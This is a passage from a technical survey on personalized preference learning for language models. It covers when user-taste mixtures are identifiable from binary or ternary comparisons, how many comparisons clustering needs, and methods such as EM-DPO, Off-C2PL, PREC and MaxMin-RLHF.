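$$b\cdot\Delta=\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_2)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_2)},$$

so each comparison gives one linear equation for the user's weights. Chidambaram and colleagues observe that the equations have a unique solution if the matrix whose rows are the feature differences has full rank, meaning that the comparisons vary in as many independent directions as there are features.

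A user with a weight of 1 on brevity and −1 on formality chooses the shorter answer 73% of the time when a pair differs by one unit in brevity only, and the more formal answer 27% of the time when a pair differs by one unit in formality only. The log-odds of these choices are 1 and −1, which equal the weights. If the shorter answer in every pair is also more formal by the same amount, the two weights cancel and the user chooses each answer half the time. No number of such pairs would distinguish this user from someone who is indifferent to both brevity and formality. A dataset can easily have this defect if one language model writes all the candidates and its short answers have a characteristic tone.

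The argument starts from choice probabilities, but a log records only single choices, so estimating even a two-feature reward takes many more than two comparisons. Each added feature increases the number needed, and Chidambaram and colleagues expect a realistic reward model to have so many features that each user would have to give a practically unlimited number of answers.

Clustering reduces the data needed from each user. If a developer already knows that some users prefer short answers and others prefer long ones, they need only enough comparisons on which the two types disagree to tell which type a user belongs to. They don't need to estimate all of the user's weights.

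### One choice among three responses

If people will answer only once, showing them three responses instead of two can make the distribution of their preferences identifiable. For example, a user might choose between one short answer and two long ones that they like equally. If $z$ is the user's reward for the short answer minus their reward for either long one, they pick the short answer with probability $e^z/(e^z+2)$. An indifferent user picks it a third of the time. Opposite tastes no longer cancel, because a strong preference for short answers can raise that probability from a third to nearly 1, while a strong dislike can only lower it to nearly 0. If half the users have $z=2$ and the other half $z=-2$, they pick the short answer 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% if all users are indifferent. The figure is 57.0% in the 70/30 population and 51.5% in the population with 60% indifferent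 users.

Expanding the probability for small differences, as before, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{e^z}{e^z+2}\right]=\tfrac13+\tfrac29\,\mathbb{E}[z]+\tfrac1{27}\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]-\tfrac1{81}\,\mathbb{E}[z^3]+\dots$$

The squared term reappears, and so does the variance. *The random coefficients logit model is identified* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2012), the published version of the 2009 working paper, proves that the whole distribution of weights is identifiable in this way. The working paper replaces the 2 in the denominator with the number $J$ of other options and shows that every coefficient is, up to a nonzero factor, a polynomial in $J$. The only nonzero integers that could be roots of such a polynomial are 1 and −1, so every coefficient is nonzero when there are two or more other options. Binary choice is the case $J=1$, where the coefficient of every even term is zero.

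Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem for prompts and responses. Apart from the linear reward and the third option, it has three conditions.

The proof requires that the moments of the weights not grow too fast, which is called the Carleman condition. This is because it recovers the distribution from its moments, and some distributions with very heavy tails share all their moments with other distributions. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions satisfy the condition, as does any distribution over a finite set of user types.

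The data must also include responses that differ by every combination of small changes in brevity, formality and the other features, around the point at which all three responses are alike. Extreme responses are unnecessary. But the features must vary continuously, and Bajari and colleagues knew of no work that had recovered a distribution of weights on discrete features. The theorem therefore does not cover a preference for bulleted lists, because whether a response contains one is a discrete feature.

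Finally, users' weights must be independent of the prompts and responses they see. Paid annotators usually receive prompts at random, so their prompts meet this condition. Ordinary users write their own, and programmers who like terse answers will ask about code more often than other people do. Responses can also depend on the weights. If a product already gives terse answers to people who seem to like them, those people mostly choose between two terse answers, and the log shows no length preference even if they have one.

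The theorem also relies on the exact formula for a three-way choice. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a common criticism of the formula's main assumption, that adding an option never changes the relative odds of the others. In the standard counterexample, a traveller chooses between a car and a red bus. Adding an identical blue bus should only split the bus passengers, but the formula predicts that the car loses passengers too. Similarly, people who do not care about length might treat two nearly identical long answers as one option and pick the short answer half the time. If they also picked the long answer half the time when it appeared with two nearly identical short ones, the formula could fit these results only by assuming two equal groups with extremely strong opposite tastes. Using three clearly different responses would reduce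 this risk.

Offering a third response helps the developer discover which types of user exist, but once those are known, a contested pair can sort users into them at least as well. Suppose the 70/30 population sees a short, a medium and a long answer, and the developer already knows both reward functions. A user who picks the short answer has a responsibility of 0.945 for the short-answer cluster, the same as after choosing short over long in a pair. About a quarter of each type will pick the medium answer, which leaves their responsibility for that cluster at 0.70.

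### Are ternary choices necessary?

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that binary comparisons are insufficient when each user provides only one. In their abstract they extend this claim to any finite amount of data per user, and in their title they call ternary preferences a necessity. However, two linked binary comparisons per user are enough under the same linear reward and similar conditions on the data.

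To see this, let $\Delta$ and $\Delta'$ be the feature differences in a user's two comparisons. The probability of choosing the first response both times is $\mathbb{E}_b[\sigma(b\cdot\Delta)\,\sigma(b\cdot\Delta')]$. Start from $\Delta=0$ and change one feature $i$ slightly. The probability changes at the rate

$$\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}_b\big[b_i\,\sigma(b\cdot\Delta')\big].$$

Expanding the remaining sigmoid gives the odd moments again, each with an extra factor of $b_i$ that makes it even. Single comparisons therefore supply the odd moments and linked ones the even moments, which together determine the distribution of $b$ if the Carleman condition holds, the features in both comparisons vary freely, and a user's two answers are independent given $b$. Ternary choices could therefore be necessary only if each user answers once or the log does not link a user's answers.

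Even then, one binary choice per person is enough if all the weight vectors lie on one side of some plane through the origin, as Gautier and Kitamura (2009) show in *Nonparametric Estimation in Random Coefficients Binary Choice Models*. The simplest way to meet this condition is for one weight to have the same sign for everyone. For example, if everyone prefers accurate answers to inaccurate ones, however slightly, no two users can have exactly opposite preferences.

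The disagreement then shows up in comparisons between answers that differ in both accuracy and length. Suppose all users have a weight of 2 on accuracy, while half have a weight of 1 on brevity and half −1. Between an accurate answer and an inaccurate one of the same length, 88% choose the accurate one. If the two answers also differ by two units of brevity, in either direction, only 74% do. If length mattered to nobody, the figure would remain 88%. Pairs that differ only in length would split 50/50 in both cases, so they would not reveal the disagreement.

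Gautier and Kitamura do not assume any particular distribution for the randomness in people's choices, but they require features that vary continuously over their whole possible range. They also warn that the problem is ill-posed, meaning that tiny errors in the measured percentages can cause large errors in the recovered distribution. A distribution can therefore be identifiable without being learnable from a realistic dataset. The same caution applies to any method that recovers high moments from small differences.

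Zhang and colleagues instead limit the number of types to two. Each type may assign any rewards to a fixed set of items, with no assumption that rewards depend on item features or are linear, and each anonymous vote compares two of the items. They prove that with at least five items, the two sets of rewards and the types' shares are generically identifiable, up to the order of the types. "Generically" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so rewards and shares drawn at random from a continuous distribution would avoid them with probability one.

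Five items are needed because four give fewer equations than unknowns. With one reward in each type fixed at zero, four items leave six rewards and one share to find, but there are only six pairs, each giving one percentage. Five items leave eight rewards and one share, and give ten percentages. Because the equations are nonlinear, having enough of them does not guarantee a single solution. Zhang and colleagues use algebraic geometry to show that it is enough to check one suitable set of parameters, which they do by computer. They prove a similar result for ternary choices, for which four items suffice.

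The lemma of Chidambaram and colleagues and the theorem of Zhang and colleagues are both correct, because they cover different sets of populations. Under the lemma, anonymous binary choices cannot recover every possible distribution, and one counterexample is enough to prove this. Under the theorem, such choices can recover almost every population of exactly two types. A population of two exact opposites is an exception, even if the split is uneven. The 70/30 population and its imitation with 60% indifferent users are both mixtures of two types, and they produce identical percentages.

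How much this matters depends on how users disagree. If they fall into a few distinct types, two types would be exact opposites only by coincidence. If tastes instead vary smoothly, with some users on either side of indifference about every feature, many users have near-exact opposites. Anonymous binary choices then leave the distribution of tastes ambiguous, and resolving it requires either several comparisons linked to the same user or choices among three options.

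Types that are nearly opposite are a practical problem even when there are only two. Suppose the long-answer type in the 70/30 population has the short-answer type's rewards with the signs reversed and the sizes increased by 10%. The two types are then no longer exact opposites, but each percentage differs by less than 0.6 points from the corresponding percentage in the population with indifferent users. A developer would need a very large sample to detect the difference.

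The theorem does not extend easily to language models either. It covers two types, and with three there would be more unknowns than percentages unless there were at least seven items. It also assumes one fixed set of items, whereas each prompt has its own set of responses. If the two types are equally common, anonymous data cannot show whether the people who prefer short answers to one prompt are the same people who prefer lists for another, unless the reward model connects the prompts. In a September 2026 survey of the field, Fang and colleagues still call such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze".

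### An experiment with opposite personalities

Chidambaram and colleagues used simulated users to test the value of offering a third option. The options came from the MPI dataset of 990 phrases, such as "act wild and crazy", each scored −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits. They defined three personalities, each as a list of trait weights. The first two were exact opposites, with 30% of the users each, and the third had the remaining 40%. Each user made one choice, picking the phrase that best fitted their personality from either two or three options, with Bradley-Terry noise.

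The researchers then fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on the choices. They compared pooled DPO with two alternatives. EM-DPO infers clusters and trains a policy for each, while the other trains a separate policy for each true personality. The table shows accuracy in percent, and its last column weights each type by its share of users.

| Method | First type | Its opposite | Third type | Average |
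|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 | 58.0 |
| EM-DPO, binary choices | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 | 58.0 |
| EM-DPO, ternary choices | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| DPO with true labels | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 | 74.4 |

The binary results are close to what the theory predicts. Since the preferences of the first two personalities cancel out, the population looks like one in which 40% of users have the third personality and 60% choose at random. Both pooled DPO and binary EM-DPO predict the choices of users with the third personality fairly well, and those of the other users barely better than chance. Inferring clusters from binary choices hardly improves average accuracy.

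Ternary choices raise accuracy for the two opposite types but lower it somewhat for the third, for which pooled DPO is more accurate than either version of EM-DPO. On average, the ternary version closes about 15% of the gap between pooled DPO and policies trained with true labels. Part of the remaining gap may come from the amount of data, because the policies with true labels were trained on a large dataset.

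It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from identifiability. A ternary choice shows that the user preferred the chosen phrase to two alternatives instead of one, so each user supplied more information about the rewards. A simpler method, which groups users by the text of the phrases they chose, was also more accurate with ternary choices than with binary ones for all three types, by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points. A fairer test would have compared ternary choices with a larger number of anonymous binary ones. If the extra binary data did not help the opposite types, the theory would have stronger support.

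The differences are small enough for chance to matter. If each accuracy was calculated from the 256 evaluation examples listed in the paper's settings, its standard error is about 3 percentage points. The scoring also slightly favours clustering, because it assigns each type the trained policy that best fits that type's own test data. The trait scores are discrete, so the experiment does not meet the theorem's condition of continuous variation. It shows a modest advantage for ternary choices in a population designed so that binary choices would fail, but does not measure how often real users' preferences are so neatly opposed.

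### What to collect

For most developers, linking users' answers is a more useful change than adding a third response, because it also makes it possible to place individual users. A collection plan that keeps both options open would include the following:

- Store a persistent user identifier with every comparison from the first day, since nobody can reconstruct the links later. A random code is enough. It should survive a change of session or device. An account that several people share will look like one person with inconsistent tastes.
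- Assign some prompts independently of user type. A small common set, served at random, can sit alongside the prompts that users write themselves. The responses to these prompts should come from the same models, with the same settings, for everyone. It is acceptable to choose a user's next question on the basis of their earlier answers, as long as the log keeps those answers and the clustering method uses them.
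- Show the same prompts, and preferably the same responses, to many users. If two users have answered the same question, the developer can compare their choices directly. Otherwise the clustering algorithm has to work out that a question about holidays and a question about tax both tested a preference for brevity, and it may be wrong.
- Include contested comparisons. A pooled result near 50/50 does not identify them, because two equally good responses also split the vote. The variance estimate of Shirali and colleagues is a better guide, and a developer could use it to rank the pairs in a pilot study. Some pairs should vary length, tone and format separately, while others should set them against accuracy.
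- Keep some uncontested comparisons too, such as a correct answer against a wrong one of the same length and style. They help distinguish careless users from users with unusual tastes.
- Offer three responses to people who are likely to answer only once, such as visitors without an account, and record all three along with the choice.

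## How many comparisons each user and each cluster need

Even if a dataset could reveal the clusters in principle, it may be too small to do so in practice. Each user must answer enough comparisons for the algorithm to identify their cluster, and the members of each cluster must together answer enough to train a policy. Exceeding one requirement does not make up for missing the other. If a million users each answer one comparison, the developer has plenty of training data but no way to sort it by cluster. Five people who each answer thousands of comparisons are easy to sort, but they may not represent anyone else.

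### Placing one user

Suppose there are two equally common types of user. On a contested comparison, members of the first type choose the short answer 70% of the time, and members of the second type choose it 30% of the time. (These are choice probabilities. In the earlier 70/30 population, the figures were the types' shares of users.)

Each short choice multiplies the odds that the user belongs to the first type by 70/30, which adds 0.85 to the log-odds. Each long choice subtracts 0.85. A user of the first type chooses short 70% of the time, so one contested comparison adds on average

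$$0.7\times0.85-0.3\times0.85=0.34.$$

Information is measured here in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A responsibility of 95% corresponds to log-odds of 2.94, so nine contested comparisons are enough on average to reach it.

Users vary widely around this average. After nine contested comparisons, about a quarter of users have split 5–4, which gives a responsibility of only 70% for the favoured cluster. If the algorithm assigns users by majority vote, it puts 10% of all users in the wrong cluster. The error rate falls to 5% with 15 contested comparisons and 4% with 17.

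The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on how strongly the user types disagree. The last column of the table assumes that the types disagree on only one comparison in four and that the rest carry no information about which type a user belongs to.

| Choice probabilities of the two types | Evidence per contested comparison (nats) | Contested comparisons for an error of about 5% or less | Total comparisons per user |
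|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.08 | 65 | 260 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.34 | 15 | 60 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.83 | 7 | 28 |
| 88% and 12% | 1.51 | 3 | 12 |

The true totals are slightly higher, because some users will by chance see fewer contested comparisons than others.

A developer who can keep asking questions can vary the number per user, for example by stopping once a user has made four more choices of one kind than of the other. With choice probabilities of 70% and 30%, this rule puts 3% of users in the wrong cluster after an average of 9.3 contested comparisons, whereas a fixed 17 comparisons for every user puts 4% in the wrong cluster. The average is lower because users whose answers are consistent from the start reach the stopping point early.

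Users in small groups need more comparisons before they can be assigned to a cluster. If one type makes up 15% of the population, its members start with log-odds of −1.73 and need about 14 contested comparisons instead of nine to reach a responsibility of 95% on average. With three or more clusters, the number of comparisons needed depends mainly on the two clusters that are hardest to tell apart.

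These figures are optimistic for two reasons. They take each type's preferences as known, but the algorithm has to learn them from the same data. They also treat a user's choices as independent once the type is known. Someone who likes short answers to factual questions and long answers to personal ones would provide less evidence than the calculation suggests.

### Filling the smallest cluster

The second budget, for each cluster, depends on the size of the smallest one. In one experiment, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users from four countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international polling data. Each simulated user answered 32 questions according to the real answer percentages for their country, and the researchers drew a rejected answer to each question at random. The 1,500 training users supplied 48,000 comparisons. British users made up 15% of the total, or about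 225 users and 7,200 comparisons, while Pakistani users made up 35% and supplied 16,800 comparisons.

At these shares, every additional British comparison requires 6.7 comparisons in total. If a policy for British users needed 20,000 comparisons, the developer would have to collect about 133,000. For a group with a 5% share, the total would be 400,000. Recruiting more members of the small group would lower these totals, but when types are hidden, nobody knows who belongs to the group until they have answered. Recruitment can help only if membership correlates with an observable trait, such as country or occupation.

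There is no general figure for how many comparisons a policy needs. In this experiment, the best EM-DPO policy for British users predicted 71.0% of their choices, compared with 68.1% for pooled DPO. For Indonesian users, who supplied about 9,600 comparisons, pooled DPO did better, with 73.2% against 71.5% for EM-DPO. Several thousand comparisons can therefore be enough for a cluster's policy to compete with one trained on all the comparisons, but they do not guarantee that it will do better.

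A developer can measure how many comparisons a cluster needs by training separate policies on a quarter, half and all of its comparisons, then testing each policy's accuracy on users left out of training. If accuracy still rises steeply between half and all of the comparisons, the cluster needs more data.

When the total number of comparisons is fixed, increasing one budget reduces the other. The next table shows four ways to allocate 48,000 comparisons in a population where 15% of users are of one type and 85% are of the other. One comparison in four is contested, with choice probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the algorithm assigns users by majority vote.

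| Users | Comparisons per user | Users in the wrong cluster | Outsiders in the smaller type's cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 4 | 30% | 71% |
| 1,500 | 32 | 13% | 45% |
| 750 | 64 | 5% | 23% |
| 375 | 128 | 1% | 5% |

The smaller type supplies 7,200 comparisons in every row. But the other type has so many more users that even a 5% error rate among them puts many of them in the small cluster. With 32 comparisons per user, nearly half of the small cluster's members would not belong there, and its policy would learn a mix of both types' preferences.

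Assigning each user to the cluster with the higher responsibility takes the types' shares into account. With 64 comparisons per user, this cuts the proportion of outsiders from 23% to about 5%, but it also puts 18% of the smaller type's members in the larger cluster.

Asking fewer people more questions also has a drawback, because each policy then depends on fewer people's prompts and habits. In the last row, the small type's policy depends on about 56 people. It would be sensible to ask each user enough questions to assign them to a cluster reliably, and to use the rest of the budget to include more users.

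### What the sample-size theorems show

Several theorems give sufficient numbers of comparisons. The bound in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* applies to a fixed set of items, such as products in a shop, which many users compare with one another. With $r$ user types of equal size, $n$ users and $m$ items, its algorithm estimates the preferences of almost all users accurately if each cluster supplies on the order of

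$$r\,\max\{m,n\}\,\log m\,\log^2 n$$

comparisons. A cluster has $n/r$ users, so if there are at least as many users as items, each user must supply on the order of $r^2\log m\log^2 n$. Doubling the number of types quadruples this figure. The minimum for any method is one comparison per user, and on the order of $m$ comparisons per cluster even if the clusters are known. The algorithm therefore comes within logarithmic factors of the minimum, provided there are only a few types.

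One of the paper's simulations tests the algorithm on sparse data from 120 users and 120 items. Each user compared an average of 357 of the 7,140 possible pairs. Any two users had only about 18 pairs in common, so comparing their choices pair by pair would give mostly noise. Instead, the algorithm gives each user a score for every item, equal to the number of times the user preferred that item minus the number of times they preferred the other item in the pair. Each item appears in about six of a user's comparisons, so the algorithm can compare two users on all 120 items. Using these scores keeps the clusters almost as far apart as using the individual choices, but reduces the noise by a factor of about $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of items. Here that factor is about 11.

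In simulations with up to eight types, the estimated preferences were quite close to the true ones when the number of clusters was right or slightly too high. The theorem's constants are far more conservative. For eight types, its condition for accurate clustering would require about 1.8 million comparisons from each of these users, or 250 times as many pairs as exist. The theorem is useful for predicting how the requirement grows, but not for determining how many comparisons a project should collect.

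The theorem's bound on the error in a cluster's estimated preferences is proportional to the sampling noise or the number of misplaced users relative to the cluster's size, whichever is larger. Once the misplaced-user term is larger, more comparisons of the same quality do not lower the bound. In this setting, placing users in clusters takes more comparisons than fitting preferences once the clusters are known. The balance may well be different for language models, because training a policy is much harder than estimating scores for 120 items.

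Park and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers responses nobody has compared before. They assume that each user's reward is a weighted sum of $k$ features, which their method learns from everyone's data. Their result bounds the average reward that users lose when each is served by their cluster's policy. Apart from constants and smaller terms, the bound is

$$\left(\frac{kK\log(N_p/k)}{N_p}+D^2\right)^{1/4},$$

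where $K$ is the number of clusters, $N_p$ is the number of comparisons per user, and $D$ measures how differently a user and their cluster choose on average. Adding clusters increases the first term, which reflects variance, and reduces the second, which reflects bias.

Because the first term of the bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons per user, halving the bound takes about 16 times as many comparisons per user when that term dominates. Recruiting more users who answer the same number of questions does not reduce that term. Park and colleagues attribute the slow rate mainly to their proof, which has to cover every possible assignment of users to clusters. Their guarantee for a separate reward model per person improves faster, with the square root of the number of comparisons. The theorem therefore describes the trade-off in choosing the number of clusters but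 does not prove that clustering saves data.

### Noise against bias when pooling users

Pooling one user's comparisons with those of similar users involves the same trade-off between noise and bias. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, work out this trade-off for a log that is already complete. Their algorithm, Off-C2PL, does not need to know the number of clusters. It begins with every user on their own, estimates the user's feature weights $\hat b$ from that user's comparisons, and calculates a margin of error $c$. It then links two users if

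$$\lVert\hat b_1-\hat b_2\rVert<\hat\gamma-\alpha\,(c_1+c_2).$$

The developer chooses the threshold $\hat\gamma$, and $\alpha$ is a safety factor of at least 1. The algorithm refits each user's weights on their own comparisons and those of the users directly linked to them.

The margin of error depends on the direction in which the user's comparisons are least informative. A thousand comparisons between responses that differ only in length leave a wide margin, because they provide no information about the user's taste in tone. A user with a wide margin remains unlinked, which avoids bad matches but does not help the users with the least data.

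If the final policy relies on the pooled data, the reward that the user loses is at most on the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt d\,\big(1+\hat\gamma\sqrt{N_1}\big)}{\sqrt{\lambda}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $N_1$ is the number of pooled comparisons from users whose tastes differ from this user's, and $\lambda$ measures how much information the pool contains about its least-covered direction. In the brackets, the 1 represents noise and the other term represents bias. A looser threshold brings in more users, which tends to raise both $\lambda$ and $N_1$.

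With a threshold of 0.1, the bias term matches the noise term once the pool contains 100 comparisons from users with different tastes. If the pool grows tenfold with the same mixture of users and the same coverage, the noise term shrinks to about a third, but the bias term does not change. The bias disappears if the threshold is no larger than the smallest true difference between clusters, but the developer does not know that difference.

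Liu and colleagues tested Off-C2PL on synthetic data and on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They gave the algorithms between 10% and 100% of each user's comparisons. Off-C2PL lost the least reward throughout, improving on k-means clustering by 61% and on another clustering method by 80%. It helped most when data were scarce.

The published margin of error is too wide to use as it stands. Suppose there are ten features and 1,500 users, each with 1,000 comparisons whose feature differences have length 1 and cover all directions evenly. At 95% confidence and with a regularisation strength of 1, the formula gives a margin of about 14, but the theory assumes that weights are at most 2 apart. A developer would have to tune the threshold and the margin on held-out choices.

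### What carries over to free text

Clustering users is easier when they choose from a fixed set of items. Users of a shop compare the same products repeatedly, so an algorithm can count how often each product wins. A language model can write a different response every time, so such counts are possible only for the common set of prompts and responses recommended in the previous section.

The theory also relies on assumptions about features. Off-C2PL assumes they are known, and Park and colleagues' guarantee assumes that a small number of learned features describes every user's reward. In a large model, fine-tuning can change the features as well as their weights. Neither the parameter count nor the width of the last layer is a safe value for $d$ or $k$. A pretrained model already represents length, tone and accuracy, so it should need much less data than its parameter count suggests, but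 these bounds don't show how much less.

The qualitative relationships are more likely to hold than the exact numbers. More clusters require more comparisons per user, comparisons between responses that always differ in the same way add little information, and if a fixed proportion of users are assigned to the wrong cluster, extra data cannot remove the resulting error.

### When different tastes make learning easier

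Differences between users can help learning as well as hinder it. If the model represents responses the same way for all users, people with different tastes can supply information about different parts of that representation. When all users weigh brevity against formality in the same ratio, their choices reveal only that combination of the two. But if some users prefer brief, informal answers and others prefer brief, formal ones, their choices help the model separate the features.

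*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) gives a condition under which this diversity makes learning efficient. Each user has their own weights on a shared set of learned features. Together, the users' weights must span every direction in which an error in the features could change the best response for some user, but they need not span any others.

When the condition holds, a method that always acts on its current best estimate loses a bounded total amount of reward, however long it runs. When the condition fails, the total loss of every method in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of interactions. For a fixed dataset, the condition makes the required number of comparisons grow with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss. Reducing the loss from 10% to 1% then takes as many extra comparisons as reducing it from 1% to 0.1%. If the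 requirement grew with $1/\varepsilon$, each of these steps would multiply the total number of comparisons by ten.

These rates depend on the strong assumptions that there is a finite set of users, that the model can represent their true rewards, and that each user's best response beats every alternative by at least a fixed margin. With this margin, the user loses nothing more once the estimate is accurate enough to rank the best response first. Free text rarely offers such a margin, because many responses are almost equally good. Kang defends the assumption by arguing that people often disagree about close comparisons anyway, so it is reasonable to treat tiny differences in quality as ties.

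The result concerns a model with separate weights for each user, but it also has implications for clusters. If all members of a cluster have identical weights, two clusters span at most two directions, and adding more users to them only reduces noise. Kang's argument therefore supports a shared representation when users differ in many ways, and it gives no reason to train a separate policy on a small cluster.

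### Remedies for thin clusters

The simplest remedy is to use fewer clusters. In the 120-user simulations, using slightly too many clusters did little harm, and when there was only one type of user, even six clusters did not raise the error much. With far too many clusters, some had few members and their estimated preferences became erratic. Merging two small clusters whose members make similar choices is therefore usually less risky than training a policy on a handful of people.

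Another approach is to let a cluster with few comparisons use information from all other users. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this with PREC, a method designed for machines such as powered exoskeletons. Every additional policy for such a device requires more safety checks, so the developer fixes the number of clusters in advance.

PREC first trains a shared encoder, a network that turns the robot's states and actions into features. The encoder learns by predicting how the state will change, using movement data from all users but none of their ratings, so noisy ratings cannot distort the features. PREC then freezes the encoder and trains a small reward model for each cluster. Users rate single stretches of movement as good or bad instead of comparing pairs, but this way of supporting small clusters would also work with comparisons.

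PREC finds the clusters by expectation-maximisation and assigns each user to the cluster that best explains their ratings. It then trains each cluster's model on all users, giving members a weight of 1 and everyone else a small weight $\nu$, which Kim and colleagues call the leak. Ordinary hard assignment would train each model only on its own members.

The leak affects small clusters most. Suppose there are 1,500 users with the same number of ratings each, and $\nu=0.05$. Outsiders account for 5% of the total weight in a cluster of 750 users, 22% in a cluster of 225, and 88% in a cluster of ten. A tiny cluster therefore gets a model close to the pooled one, and the two models diverge as the cluster gains members. This protects against sampling noise, but it also pulls a small group with truly unusual tastes towards the majority.

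Kim and colleagues prove that each round improves a single objective or leaves it unchanged, provided the assumed cluster shares stay fixed, but the method can still settle at a poor solution. In four simulated walking and running tasks with simulated users, PREC grouped users more accurately than the comparison methods. When ratings were few and noisy, its policies also scored higher on three measures of social welfare than a single shared policy or a separate policy for each user. These experiments support sharing data between clusters in general but do not show how large a leak would suit a language model.

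If users are still available, the developer can choose which comparisons they make next. Liu and colleagues extend Off-C2PL to do this with A2-Off-C2PL, which selects the prompt and pair of responses for a given user that add the most information about the least-covered direction in the pooled data. Suppose the log contains 1,000 comparisons that vary in length and only ten that vary in tone. Ten more that vary in tone would double the information about tone, while ten more that vary in length would add little about length. Liu and colleagues show that one chosen comparison can be worth up to $d$ ordinary ones when a few poorly covered directions limit performance.

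In experiments, A2-Off-C2PL started with 20% of the logged data and then collected comparisons for 500 rounds. It did 58% better than the same method with randomly chosen comparisons, and 88% better than an active method that used no logged data.

A2-Off-C2PL is designed to estimate a user's weights as well as possible, but a developer doesn't need that much detail to place someone in a known cluster. The best question for placing a user is the one on which the remaining candidate clusters disagree most. If the clusters disagreed on every question, the 60 comparisons in the earlier example would fall to 15. Choosing such questions requires a first estimate of the clusters, so this method works best after a pilot study in which all users answer the same questions.

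### How many comparisons real people supply

Park and colleagues' test on real choices shows how much the number of comparisons per user and the number per cluster can differ. They used the Reddit TL;DR data, which includes an ID for the worker who made each comparison. They selected the five workers with the most comparisons and sampled 5,373 training comparisons from each, 26,865 in total. They used another 1,238 comparisons per worker for validation.

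These workers supplied about 90 times the 60 comparisons in the earlier example. Even if the two types chose a response 60% and 40% of the time, with one comparison in four contested, 260 would have been enough to place each worker, so placement was unlikely to be the main difficulty. The researchers set the number of clusters to two. With five workers, the smaller cluster could have at most two members, so its reward model had at most 10,746 comparisons.

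With an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the clustered reward models predicted the workers' choices significantly better than a single reward model did. The first 70% of the model's layers were frozen and the rest were trained. Training only a final layer on top of a fully frozen language model worked less well, which suggests that some of the data went into improving the features as well as learning the workers' individual tastes.

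The experiment shows that clustering can help when each person supplies thousands of comparisons, but not that it would help with ordinary users. Five people are also too few to reveal what groups exist in a population. The most active paid workers are unusual too. A chatbot user who answered one comparison a week would take more than a year to reach 60.

The simulated GlobalOpinionQA users, with 32 comparisons each, are closer to what a product might collect. If two user types differed on one comparison in four, each user would supply eight informative answers. If one type chose a given response 70% of the time and the other 30%, about one user in eight would end up in the wrong cluster. At 88% and 12%, almost everyone would be placed correctly.

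A developer with an existing log can do the same calculation for each user, using the number of contested comparisons the user has answered and an estimate of how strongly the types disagree on them. The median user is a better guide than the average, because a few very active people can supply most of the comparisons in a log.

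## Inferring clusters and training a separate policy for each

At the start, a developer has neither user clusters nor a policy for each cluster. If the clusters were known, the developer could simply run DPO once on each cluster's comparisons. Placing users would also be simple given a good policy for each user type, because a user's choices would fit one policy better than the others. One approach is to cluster users before training anything, using the texts they preferred. The other methods alternate between placing users and training models, using the result of each step to improve the next.

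### Clustering users by the texts they preferred

Chidambaram and colleagues used the first approach as a baseline for their own method. They used the language model RoBERTa-Large to convert each text a user had preferred into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and averaged the embeddings for each user. They then divided the users into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each user to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. They ran DPO separately on each cluster.

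Texts with similar embeddings may share a subject, a style or both, and k-means tends to group them by whichever varies most. In a simplified embedding with one number for subject and one for length, programmers' preferred texts might average +5 on subject and travellers' −5, while users who like short answers average +1 on length and those who like long answers −1. Both length preferences are equally common among programmers and travellers. Splitting the users by subject puts each of them 1 unit from the centre of their cluster, and splitting them by length puts them 5 units away. K-means minimises the squared distances, so it separates programmers from travellers. Each cluster then contains both length preferences, and its policy learns the same compromise between short and long answers as pooled DPO, but from half the data.

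Assigning prompts at random reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If individual texts vary by about 5 units in subject, a user's average over 32 texts still varies by about 0.9 units, nearly as much as the 1 unit that taste contributes. Subtracting the rejected text's embedding from the preferred one's before averaging helps more. Both texts answer the same prompt, so most of the subject cancels and the difference in length remains. This is imperfect, because the difference between short and long code may be quite unlike that between a short and a long itinerary.

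In the experiment with simulated users from four countries, all users drew their questions from the same pool, so a question's subject did not depend on the user's type. With countries weighted by their shares of users, the k-means policies predicted 74.1% of choices and the EM-DPO policies 74.2%, even though k-means had only two clusters. On the personality phrases, EM-DPO was two to three percentage points more accurate than k-means. Neither experiment included users who write their own prompts, for whom clustering by text is most likely to go wrong.

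### Placing each user with the model that best explains their choices

Park and colleagues place users by their choices instead of their texts. Each cluster $k$ has a reward model $r_k$, which gives a probability to every choice that a user made. The method looks for the reward models that solve

$$\max_{r_1,\dots,r_K}\;\sum_i\;\max_k\;\sum_j \log P_{r_k}(\text{choice } j \text{ of user } i).$$

The inner maximum places user $i$ in the cluster whose model gives their choices the highest probability. The outer maximum fits each model to the users in its cluster. The topic of a user's prompts affects the clustering much less than in k-means, because a model scores well only if it predicts which of two answers to the same prompt the user picked.

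This is a hard assignment, because every user counts fully towards one cluster. Chidambaram and colleagues also classify the clustering in *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) as hard. *MaxMin-RLHF* learns several reward models by expectation-maximisation, then trains one policy to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. Chakraborty and colleagues use film reviews to illustrate the need for several reward models. In their example, most users prefer positive reviews and don't care about length, while a minority prefer concise reviews and don't care about sentiment. A policy trained on a single reward model wrote very positive reviews and ignored conciseness. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the distance between the single reward model and a group's own reward model. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share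 of the population falls.

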